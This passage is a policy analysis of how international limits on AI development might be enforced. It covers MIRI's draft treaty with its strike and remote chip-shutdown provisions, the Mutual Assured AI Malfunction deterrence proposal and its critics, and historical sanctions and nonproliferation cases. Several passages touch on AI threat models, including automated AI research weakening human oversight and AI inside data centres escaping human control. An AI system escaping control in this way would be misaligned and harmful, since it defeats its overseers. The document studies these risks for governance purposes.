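In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing for a worldwide ban. Its website carries another version of the treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The wording of *Article XII* is almost the same in both, but the institutions around it are very different:

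| | The book's draft | The November 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The five permanent Security Council members and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Most council decisions | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approved if the agency does not reply within 30 days or extend its review | Need approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
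| Review of Protective Actions | Council reports to a conference of all parties | Council only |
| Amendments to the main text | Acceptance by all parties | Consensus of the council |

The report's version is probably easier for the United States and China to accept, because neither can be outvoted. But it gives the other parties very little say over rules under which they could be bombed.

The commentary on gathering chips into monitored sites also changed. If Anyone Builds It notes that concentration makes sites easier to strike, and cites Natanz and Fordow. Iran had agreed to keep its working centrifuges at those two plants, and both were later bombed. The report drops the example and describes concentrated chips as easier to "surveil and disable". Any government that remembers Iran will see that registering a data centre also shows its rivals where to strike.

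### Why the authors state the threat openly

Arms control treaties usually leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it because they regard deterrence as central to the agreement and think a clear threat deters better. Stating the threat also let them include limits on it. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft presents the agreement as a way to avert military conflict by giving frightened states alternatives to attacking each other.

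Yudkowsky argues that wars often start because one side fails to foresee what the other will fight over. He cites Hitler's misreading of British warnings about Poland as a possible example. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, he would want diplomats to tell it that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but would go ahead with the strike despite the risk.

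This is a good argument against vagueness, which weakened Obama's red line in Syria. But a government can understand a threat and still not believe it. The United States did not bomb North Korea's reactor in 1994, when North Korea had enough plutonium for at most a few bombs. For North Korea to believe Yudkowsky's message now, it would have to know that American and Chinese leaders fear a data centre far more than American leaders feared that reactor.

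### Whether the treaty could bind states that never signed

A treaty cannot impose obligations on a state without its consent. Parties could agree not to sell chips to outsiders, as far as their trade agreements allow. They could also agree not to call each other's air strikes aggression, but that would not make a strike on a country outside the treaty lawful.

A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's article objected that they knew of no treaty that authorises force against a non-signatory that has not first attacked a member. Yudkowsky had offered Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak as a precedent, but the reader pointed out that the strike was unlawful and that the Security Council had condemned it.

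Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions the UN placed on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedent for acting against a state that withdraws. Those sanctions were binding because the Security Council imposed them under the UN Charter. The Council could likewise make an AI limit binding on every UN member and authorise force to uphold it. If the United States and China both supported this, only Britain, France or Russia could veto it.

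Strikes on states that sign may be lawful, because force used with a state's consent does not breach the Charter, and a party arguably consents in advance to strikes on its own territory by accepting Article XII. But a government could announce that it was withdrawing its consent as soon as it learned that an attack was coming, and it is doubtful that its earlier signature would still count.

### Whether self-defence covers a training run

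Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which many lawyers extend to imminent attacks. Scher and colleagues argue that the scale and speed of the danger may make pre-emptive action necessary. But their text applies the test of imminence to the forbidden AI work, not to an attack, so a strike on those grounds would still be preventive.

In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen concluded that China's AI development was "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were writing about ordinary competition in AI, not a project that might kill everyone. The best defence of the draft treaty is that there may be no chance to stop an uncontrollable system once it exists, so the threat has to count as imminent at the last point when it can be stopped. This argument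 would require governments to agree about the danger, in which case they could probably get a Security Council resolution. Without agreement, any state could use the same reasoning to justify attacking a rival's most advanced technology.

Sabotage is easier to defend legally. Corn and Jensen think that most cyber operations, including corrupting a rival's training data, fall short of a use of force. Such operations can still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters that the other state may decide for itself. Whether an operation is coercive depends largely on its intended result. Secretly making a model worse might be lawful, but sabotage might be unlawful if it is meant to dictate another state's choices. A public statement under Article XII, with its conditions for stopping, would make that intention hard to deny. The problem is smaller when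 the target is a party to the treaty, because it has already accepted limits on its training.

### When the violator sits on the council

Suppose American intelligence finds what looks like a secret Chinese cluster. The United States can ask for a challenge inspection, and the draft allows up to twenty a year in each country. But each inspection needs the council's consensus, so China can block it. China can also block a finding that it broke the agreement, and any sanctions that would follow. The United States could do the same if it were the violator, and a council member that launched a strike could block a finding that the strike was unjustified.

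The draft partly makes up for this by not leaving detection to the council. The United States and China each run their own verification, and the technical body must give both of them everything it learns. Either can then take Protective Actions alone. In the hardest case, enforcement therefore depends on one nuclear power's willingness to attack another. The same is largely true of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the form of deterrence by sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes, which involves no treaty. Smaller parties formally have the same right to act alone, but they are unlikely to bomb the United States or China.

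Finke expects that under ordinary treaty enforcement, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Enforcement under the book's draft treaty is somewhat stronger, because a majority of its fifteen-member council could order an inspection of a permanent member. But that state could still refuse to admit the inspectors, and the United States and China might not sign a treaty that let others outvote them.

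Weak verification could leave even willing states without solid evidence to act on. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher worried that both governments might hide some chips before inspectors arrived. He said small data centres and secret research would be the hardest to check, and that the proposal also lacked political will.

### Giving each party a key to the others' chips

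Scher and colleagues mention two ways to stop a violator without bombing it. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's large clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. Alternatively, every new chip could need a licence approved by several governments to keep running. If a state broke the agreement, the others would stop approving its licences and its chips would stop working.

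This form of denial would take much less nerve. No pilot has to fly into defended airspace, and a government would find it easier to withhold an approval than to order an attack. The legal case is also stronger, because each party would have agreed to the mechanism and withholding a licence is not a use of force. Article VII already mentions remote deactivation, but it gives the power to the council, so a violator on the council could veto its use. To restrain the United States or China, the switch has to work on one government's decision.

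The technology for enforcing limits through AI chips is not ready. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes mechanisms in the chips that would act as "a trusted third party" between states, including operating licences and limits on where a chip can run. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that could resist a capable state's secret attempts to break them. They think engineers could retrofit existing chips in another one to two years, if governments already knew where the chips were. Until then, older chips without locks would keep working even if states agreed to restrict them.

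A state that makes its own chips could also escape the limits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that such a state could go back to producing unrestricted chips, though others would have time to react while it built up a supply. The paper suggests spreading the supply chain so that no country or bloc could make the chips alone. China would then have to give up its effort to rely less on foreign chips.

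The larger difficulty is assuring states that their rivals would use an off switch only to enforce limits on AI. A government that could switch off its rival's data centres might do so over Taiwan or a trade dispute, and hospitals and banks may depend on the same machines. Even the brief withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 alarmed European officials. If each side could switch off the other's data centres, fear of retaliation would discourage misuse somewhat, but the side that relied more on AI would have more to lose. Hackers might also find a way to use the switch.

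*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI paper, says states might build a coordinated "Off Switch" after a period of threatening each other with sabotage, but does not say how they would get from one to the other. It suggests that early agreements against secret AI projects may be critical, because a switch in every declared data centre would not stop an undeclared one from running.

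## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: threats of sabotage without a treaty

The draft treaty depends on the United States and China agreeing to limit themselves. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers would restrain each other's AI projects even without an agreement, by threatening to sabotage them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

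### Why states would attack a rival's AI project

If one country alone builds superintelligence and can control it, that country may soon have weapons that nobody else can match, and perhaps a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. If it cannot control the system, the system may threaten everyone. Other governments are in danger either way, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect them to disable the project before it finishes. A promise to use the system peacefully would do little to reassure them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that such a promise by the United States would reassure Russia at all.

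The argument also depends on AI projects being easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja think they are, for now. Frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres so large and hot that builders cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but it would lose time to its competitors.

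Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang partly predict that states will behave like this and partly recommend that they do it in a more orderly way. They want governments to discuss their red lines, make clear how they would escalate, allow some verification, and avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals become alarmed. They hope this arrangement would last for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

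The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. A state practising MAIM, however, strikes first, at a project it thinks will endanger it later. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is less encouraging now than when they made it in September 2025, since the United States has bombed Iran again and inspectors still cannot account for the uranium.

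### The ladder and the red line

MAIM's escalation ladder starts with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. States would need little resolve to take the lower steps, because they already spy on and hack each other, but they would need a great deal to launch a missile strike on another nuclear power's territory.

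The proposed red line is fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without human researchers. A country with a lead of a few months normally keeps a lead of about that size, but if its AI systems could do years of research in those months, its rivals might never catch up. Human oversight would also be at its weakest, which raises the risk of losing control. States could keep training and selling AI below this line, so MAIM forbids much less than the draft treaty.

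### A red line that is hard to see

David Abecassis, writing for MIRI in *Refining MAIM*, doubts that outsiders could monitor automated AI research. Because AI's abilities grow gradually, there may be no clear day on which research becomes fully automatic. Foreign spies would have to notice the change, and their government would have to act before the automated research produced something decisive. Drawing the line earlier, at models capable of doing such research, would also be difficult because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too, and developers can add abilities to a model after training.

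Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, since the state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening targets it can already observe, such as a rival's ordinary AI projects or assets outside AI, but Abecassis expects states to resist such blackmail. Jason Ross Arnold likewise argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

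Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to react. If it turned out to be faster, inspections could support an earlier red line. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be.

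That example answers only part of the objection. The United States can be vague about its response because it would certainly notice if its power grid failed, but a government watching a foreign AI company might not know that anything had happened. Abecassis would rather draw the line at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which outsiders can observe. This line would be easier to enforce, but it would restrict far more AI development, much like the treaty's compute limits but without an agreement between states.

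### Delay or defeat

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project, partly because Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied and spread out, and its operators might notice an attack and cut the power before it did much damage.

MIRI has some further evidence from tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments in an imagined crisis. In two such games about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides continued their projects more slowly. Abecassis had not seen a game in which sabotage, or even missile strikes, stopped AI development. The sample is small, and the results depend on what the players and organisers believe about AI.

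In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that threats of sabotage could become less effective over time. As training came to need less compute, there would eventually be no large data centre to attack. Stronger computer security could also make covert sabotage and cyberattacks useless, leaving only the threat of missile strikes. They still think deterrence deserves study, because a few extra years could help researchers make AI safer.

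Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. This is reasonable if the attackers also limit their own AI development. If China damaged American data centres while expanding its own, Washington would probably see the sabotage as an attempt to win the race and would have little reason to stop.

### When giving up costs as much as being sabotaged

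Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) wrote one of the first responses to MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, for RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. They argue that halting an AI programme would carry "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". A government would lose its programme whether it gave in or was sabotaged for refusing, so it has reason to continue in case the attack fails or never comes.

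Hendrycks and Khoja answer that attackers can direct their threats at the riskiest methods, above all recursion, to push a rival towards safer ones. They add that the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project even if nobody attacked. If it rejected all talks and continued, they argue, other states would know its intentions and could justify "sober next steps".

The first answer is the strongest. If sabotage threatens only recursion, a government is clearly better off complying, because it keeps its data centres and the rest of its AI industry, which it may lose if it refuses. But the target must believe that its rivals can tell recursion from ordinary research, which is hard to believe given Abecassis's doubts about monitoring. It must also believe that they will leave ordinary research alone, which is hard to believe because they have an interest in weakening a competitor.

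In the last answer, the "next steps" go beyond disabling the AI project, so the attackers would be punishing the country as well as denying it superintelligence. Defiance would then have worse consequences for the country, but the attackers would need more resolve and run a greater risk of war.

### Recognising the danger in time

Governments will not risk much to stop a danger they do not believe in, and Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect them to be slow to believe in the danger of a rival's AI. Most people regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous, and MAIM requires leaders to reverse that view. Leaders would also need to be very sure that the rival's AI would be decisive. China has usually been only months behind the United States and could probably steal American models, so its leaders may never think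 the gap is worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it is routine for intelligence agencies to spy on rivals' technology and for military hackers to prepare attacks on it. They assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do. They also expect attitudes to change, as attitudes toward nuclear weapons did, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

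Some evidence suggests that Chinese analysts pay attention. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, as part of American state power, even though a private company built it. But analysts do not decide whether to attack, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr, early 2026) reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

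### The risks to the saboteur

A state that sabotages a nuclear power may face retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of such a response. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that the United States could deter sabotage by promising massive retaliation and protecting its data centres.

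Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit that many to stop a training run, because the largest runs take place at a few sites. But keeping a country from starting another run is harder, and Mazarr's objection applies fully to that task.

The RAND critics worry most about a mistaken attack. Each side would watch the other's AI work for signs of a breakthrough that even the developers might not recognise, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race for superintelligence creates this danger whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that agreed escalation ladders and red lines would reduce it. They also reject RAND's charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", because they regard a bid for total dominance as the real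 aggression.

A government frightened of a rival's AI might attack even if it had never heard of MAIM. But discussing red lines could commit governments to act on them, and a leader who has promised to stop a rival from automating AI research may find it hard to ignore a doubtful intelligence report that it has begun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose an AI race, could not determine whether deterrence or racing carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

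### Delaney's estimate

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney divides the prediction into three premises and estimates how likely each is. The example assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur, though Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack because it has less hope of catching up.

| Premise | Estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
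| If so, China sabotages American AI and delays it by at least six months | About 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down to avoid a third world war | About 60% |
| All three are true | About 25% |

The main doubt about the first premise is that even superintelligence might not be able to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon. On the second, China has reason to fear American attempts at regime change, but also to fear retaliation for sabotage. It might order sabotage more readily if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. On the third, Delaney expects American voters to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, though some politicians would call a compromise surrender. China could make a compromise easier by limiting its own AI as well.

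Multiplying the first two figures gives a 42 per cent chance that China seriously delays American AI. The chance that China does so and the United States refuses to back down is about 17 per cent. In that case there could be a war, or American companies might move their work to protected sites and continue. These numbers are one analyst's judgements, and a small change in each would change the combined probability a lot. If all three premises were 80 per cent likely, it would be 51 per cent.

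The second premise covers actions ranging from hacking to nuclear strikes, which require very different levels of resolve. One reader commenting on the review estimated the chance of low-level Chinese sabotage at about 95 per cent and of direct strikes at about 20 per cent.

### Which side is more likely to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether states might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely. Patell and Guest place them at the opposite end of the debate from Hendrycks and his co-authors.

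RAND published a later version of the study. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, quotes the four factors it uses:

1. How large and fast a shift in power the state expects.
2. How well an attack would work.
3. What the attack would cost.
4. Whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable anyway.

The risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage to whoever gets it first. MAIM depends on leaders believing something very similar, because otherwise they would not carry out their threats. Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because explaining how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely.

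Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This suggests more reason to worry about a leader that already has AGI and attacks others to stop them from getting it than about the usual MAIM scenario, in which the country that is behind attacks the leader. Israel was in a comparable position in 1981, when it already had nuclear weapons and bombed Iraq's reactor. A leader may be more willing to attack because it is stronger and has less to fear from retaliation. But a country that bombs its rivals' data centres while keeping its own AGI is protecting an advantage, and others would have little reason to accept this as enforcement of a common limit.

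### Restraint and resilience as alternatives

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely, keep investing in AI so as not to fall far behind, and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents. Mazarr considers this preparation the most important part. It includes hiding, spreading out and protecting AI facilities, improving cybersecurity, and planning for disasters. The aim is to make each country confident enough in its own position that it has no reason to strike first.

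Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. If that is right, countries have time to adapt and little to gain from attacking early. But if AI that recursively improves itself could open a decisive lead within months, a country that had prepared for gradual change might be unprepared for the real danger. Protecting data centres would also do little to help if the AI inside them escaped human control, though Mazarr's plan does include work on AI alignment and control.

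In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a related plan for the United States to make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds the economic argument that countries that handle accidents and misuse well will gain more from AI in the long run.

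It is hard to make a promise of restraint credible. Patell and Guest explain that a government might sincerely promise not to crush its rivals, then change its mind or lose office once AI made crushing them easy. The usual penalties for breaking a promise, such as a damaged reputation, may seem minor compared with world dominance. But rivals will probably be unsure whether dominance is possible or whether the United States would abuse it, so even partial reassurance could keep them from starting a war. One way to reassure them is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how an AI model behaves. Delaney suspects that Washington would be reluctant to bind itself that much.

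Resilience would also make an AI limit harder to enforce. A data centre that can survive a rival's preventive attack can also survive a strike meant to stop a forbidden training run. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, deterrence by sabotage requires security strong enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists, but weak enough for rival states to monitor and disrupt each other's projects. Even then, the paper rates the risk of war as high, compared with low for an internationally agreed halt. Governments may be unwilling to leave their most valuable data centres exposed on purpose.

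## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below gives answers to the five questions for the two AI proposals and for each case in which governments tried to make a state give something up. It leaves out the Gulf data centre strikes because Iran attached no demand about AI to them, and the order to Anthropic because the target was a company. Some answers are judgements, especially those about what a government hoped to gain.

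| Case | Detection in time | Will to act | Could it stop the project? | Other losses | Hoped-for gain | Highest rung | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981–1991 | Reactor yes, secret programme no | High in Israel | Reactor only | Few before 1990 | A counter to Israel's arsenal | Limited strike | Larger secret programme, ended by a war over Kuwait |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Poor, with a false alarm in 2002 | High | Yes | Trade, with no sure way to regain it | A chance to rebuild later | War | Disarmed, then invaded |
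| Iran, 2002–2026 | Good until June 2025, poor since | High in Israel and the US | Delay of disputed length | Oil income, later leaders and infrastructure | Security and bargaining power | War | No known bomb, uranium unaccounted for |
| South Korea, 1970s | Good | High | Yes, through suppliers | Loans and the US alliance | Insurance against US withdrawal | Threatened sanctions | Gave up |
| Taiwan, 1970s–1988 | Good, with a spy inside | High | Yes | Nuclear supplies and US protection | Insurance against US withdrawal | Threatened sanctions | Gave up |
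| North Korea, since 1992 | Good for plutonium, late for enrichment | High for sanctions, low for force | Plutonium freeze of eight years | Little trade to lose | Survival of the regime | Sanctions | Dozens of warheads |
| Libya, to 2003 | Parts found at sea | High | Yes, it relied on imports | Trade and diplomatic ties | Small | Interdiction | Gave up, ruler overthrown in 2011 |
| Syria, 2012–2024 | Attacks yes, hidden stocks no | Doubtful in 2013, limited later | Strikes no, removal mostly | Perhaps defeat by the rebels | Survival in a civil war | Limited strikes | Gave up most, kept using gas |
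| Cocaine, since 1986 | Good for fields, poor for traffickers | High in the US | No, production moves | Aid for governments, little for farmers | Income | Boat strikes and a raid on Caracas | Output quadrupled in a decade |
| Chip controls on China, since 2022 | Partial, with much smuggling | High but changeable | Slows it | None that complying would avoid | Parity or a lead in AI | Sanctions | Some months behind, building its own chips |
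| Draft AI treaty | Good for large clusters | Force allowed, not required | Unknown | Access to chips | Dominance | Strikes allowed | No state has adopted it |
| MAIM | Doubtful | Disputed | Probably only a delay | Perhaps a wider war | Dominance | Wider hostilities | Untested |

Military force brought less clear results than milder pressure. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes without being attacked, while Iraq and Iran went through wars. But enforcers mostly turned to force after milder pressure had failed, so they used it on the hardest cases, which partly explains its poor record.

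### Patterns, and how few cases support them

Enforcers did best against states that depended on them. The evidence for this is mainly South Korea and Taiwan, which are nearly one case because both faced the same enforcer in the same decade and wanted a bomb for the same reason. Libya fits less well because it depended on imports, not on American protection. The pattern may still matter a good deal because, according to the Center for New American Security's *What’s Making Some Countries Daydream About Nukes Again?* (2025), most countries that might now seek a bomb are American allies and partners.

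Great-power patrons helped three of the violators. China kept North Korea's economy going, and Russian or Chinese vetoes protected Syria and Iran from new UN penalties. But the United States fired missiles at Syria despite Russia's support for the Syrian government, and neither Russia nor China stopped the attacks on Iran. Patrons seem to be much better at blocking Security Council action than at stopping a government that is willing to act without the Council.

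The enforcers lost their inspectors because of air strikes on Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025. After the attack on Iran, critics cited by Lawfare warned that other states might also cooperate less with safeguards. In 1991, however, force led to far more intrusive inspection in Iraq, because Iraq had lost a war and had to accept the victors' terms. The safest conclusion from these three cases is that bombing a state without defeating it puts inspection at risk.

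Iraq, Iran and Libya all suffered invasion, sanctions or bombing after disarming or accepting limits. The enforcers had different reasons each time, but that would do little to reassure a government deciding whether to trust them.

The drug trade is the only case that supports the contrast between few and many producers. Cocaine, unlike uranium, also has millions of paying customers, so the number of producers may not explain the whole difference. The Taliban did suppress a drug crop despite its many growers.

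### Sanctions across many cases

Larger studies can test some of these patterns. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 cases of sanctions used or threatened between 1914 and 2000, which gave them 204 observations. They scored each from 1 to 4 both on how far the sender got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if it scored at least 3 on both. By this measure, 34 per cent succeeded at least partly.

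The success rate depended on the demand. Modest demands, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded 51 per cent of the time. Attempts to weaken a country's military potential, probably the closest category to an arms limit, succeeded in 9 of 29 cases, or 31 per cent, but that group includes the two world wars.

The data support the pattern about dependence. Sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of cases where the two countries had been on cordial terms and 19 per cent where they had been hostile. Most of the successes against hostile countries also involved force or the threat of it. The evidence for the pattern about patrons is weaker. Episodes in which another major power helped the target lasted more than thirteen years on average, and the rest under six, but Hufbauer and his co-authors point out that a long episode also gives a patron more time to step in.

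They advise enforcers to impose heavy sanctions at once, because a target given time will find new suppliers and rally its public. Excluding Iraq, an extreme case, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of its national income, twice as much as failed ones. Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4. Both are far longer than the roughly one year of breakout time that the 2015 deal gave Iran's opponents.

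Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, went through an earlier edition of the same data, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only 5:

| Pape's verdict on the 40 claimed successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force, used directly or indirectly, settled the matter | 18 |
| No evidence that the target made the concession | 8 |
| Not a case of economic sanctions | 6 |
| Impossible to determine | 3 |
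| Genuine success | 5 |

By Pape's count, sanctions succeeded in about 4 per cent of cases. He thinks they fail because nationalism makes people willing to endure hardship, modern states can find substitutes for lost imports, and unpopular rulers can shift the burden onto their opponents, as Saddam Hussein did for more than a decade.

Much of the gap exists because the researchers asked different questions. Pape wanted to know what sanctions achieve on their own, while Hufbauer and his co-authors asked whether they made a real contribution, sometimes alongside force. The political scientist David Baldwin also considered whether people in this debate were talking about different things. Enforcers who are prepared to escalate from sanctions to force need not dismiss the 18 cases that ended in force, since sanctions may have weakened the target first. Pape's analysis is more relevant to enforcers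 who will never go beyond sanctions.

### Military threats and strikes

Threats of force have a somewhat better record. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it refused. The target complied in full in 87 (41 per cent).

Stronger states' threats succeeded less often. Challengers that spent more than the target on their armed forces succeeded 36 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those that spent less. States with nuclear weapons succeeded in 6 of 33 threats against states without them. Sechser suggests that a powerful challenger gives its target more reason to protect a reputation for standing firm. This fits the assurance dilemma, since a weak state that yields once to a strong one may expect further demands. But strong states may also demand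 more, or make threats over matters that weaker states would leave alone, and Sechser's comparisons do not adjust for this. He notes that another study found states with nuclear superiority more likely to win crises. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent.

Targets complied half the time when the challenger mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres, compared with one time in eight when it did neither. Moving troops may have made the threat believable, or governments may have moved them mainly in the disputes they cared about most. More than half the threats involved territory, so the figures are only a rough guide to enforcing a ban on weapons or computing.

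The evidence on bombing is much thinner. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and found that peacetime strikes caused a modest delay. Wartime raids caused less, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. Strikes worked best when they came well before the target state was close to building a bomb, which is when they were hardest to justify under international law.

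The finding about peacetime strikes rests on very few cases. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), the same two researchers, Fuhrmann and Kreps, counted only two, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007. Their count leaves out American missile strikes on Iraqi sites in 1993 and 1998. The programmes Israel struck each depended on one main site. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, and doubted that one would work, because Iran had spread out its plants, might have hidden others and had the skills to rebuild. The attack came thirteen years later, and their doubts about its effect look sound so far, except that Iran has shown no public sign of rebuilding quickly.

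In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps also studied when governments are willing to strike, using cases from 1941 to 2000 that included attacks governments seriously considered but did not make. They found little support for the idea that fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation deters attackers. A strong sense of threat mattered more. But those fears did influence particular decisions, as Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear plants but held back partly because of the expected military consequences. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant, then called it off at the last minute, partly for fear of condemnation.

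Governments are more likely to strike an authoritarian state with which they have a history of violent conflict. They have picked targets for being enemies rather than for breaking rules. Iraq's reactor was under international safeguards when Israel bombed it, and in the early 1960s there was no non-proliferation treaty for China to break. A government's willingness to bomb an old enemy is therefore weak evidence that it would enforce a common rule against a friendly or neutral state.

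### The threats that nobody tests

Like Pauly's counts of US threats, the success rates above leave out governments that held back because they expected a penalty. Sechser deliberately excluded threats meant to deter, and points out that some of the most important, such as those against invasion, work without anyone stating them.

Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed can greatly understate their effect, because it leaves out governments that the threat deterred. Suppose 50 governments want a forbidden weapon, and 40 drop the idea because they expect sanctions. Ten go ahead, and sanctions stop two of them. The success rate for imposed sanctions would be 20 per cent, although sanctions or the threat of them had stopped 42 of the 50 governments. Miller's study of nuclear sanctions found a similar pattern.

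However, the hidden successes are easy to exaggerate. If 35 of those 40 governments never really wanted the weapon, the threat stopped 7 of 15, or 47 per cent. Enforcers also choose whom to threaten. They may spare states that they expect to defy them or that they need for other purposes, as the United States did with Pakistan in the 1980s, which would make the visible record look better than it should.

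Some direct evidence suggests that punishing one state can restrain others. A 2007 study by Petrescu, cited by Hufbauer and his co-authors, found that sanctions against one side in a military conflict modestly reduced new conflicts over the next five years, both by that state and by others in a similar position. It is less clear whether bombing has the same effect. Matthew Kroenig, a national security strategist, argued after the June 2025 strikes on Iran that other leaders would now have to fear a "devastating confrontation with the Pentagon". The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* rejects that view. A government could also conclude that it should build its bomb faster or hide it better, as Iraq did after 1981.

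### Whether treaties need coercion at all

Some scholars think punishment is overrated as a way to secure compliance. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states generally try to keep their treaties, because they helped to write them and because officials follow an established rule by default. They attribute most violations to ambiguous wording, a government's inability to do what it promised, or changed conditions. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use, and would rather settle disputes over what a treaty means, help weak governments to comply, and make every state's conduct easier to see. Political scientists call this the managerial school.

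Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure how well states comply overall. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore treat the idea that states tend to comply as a useful working assumption.

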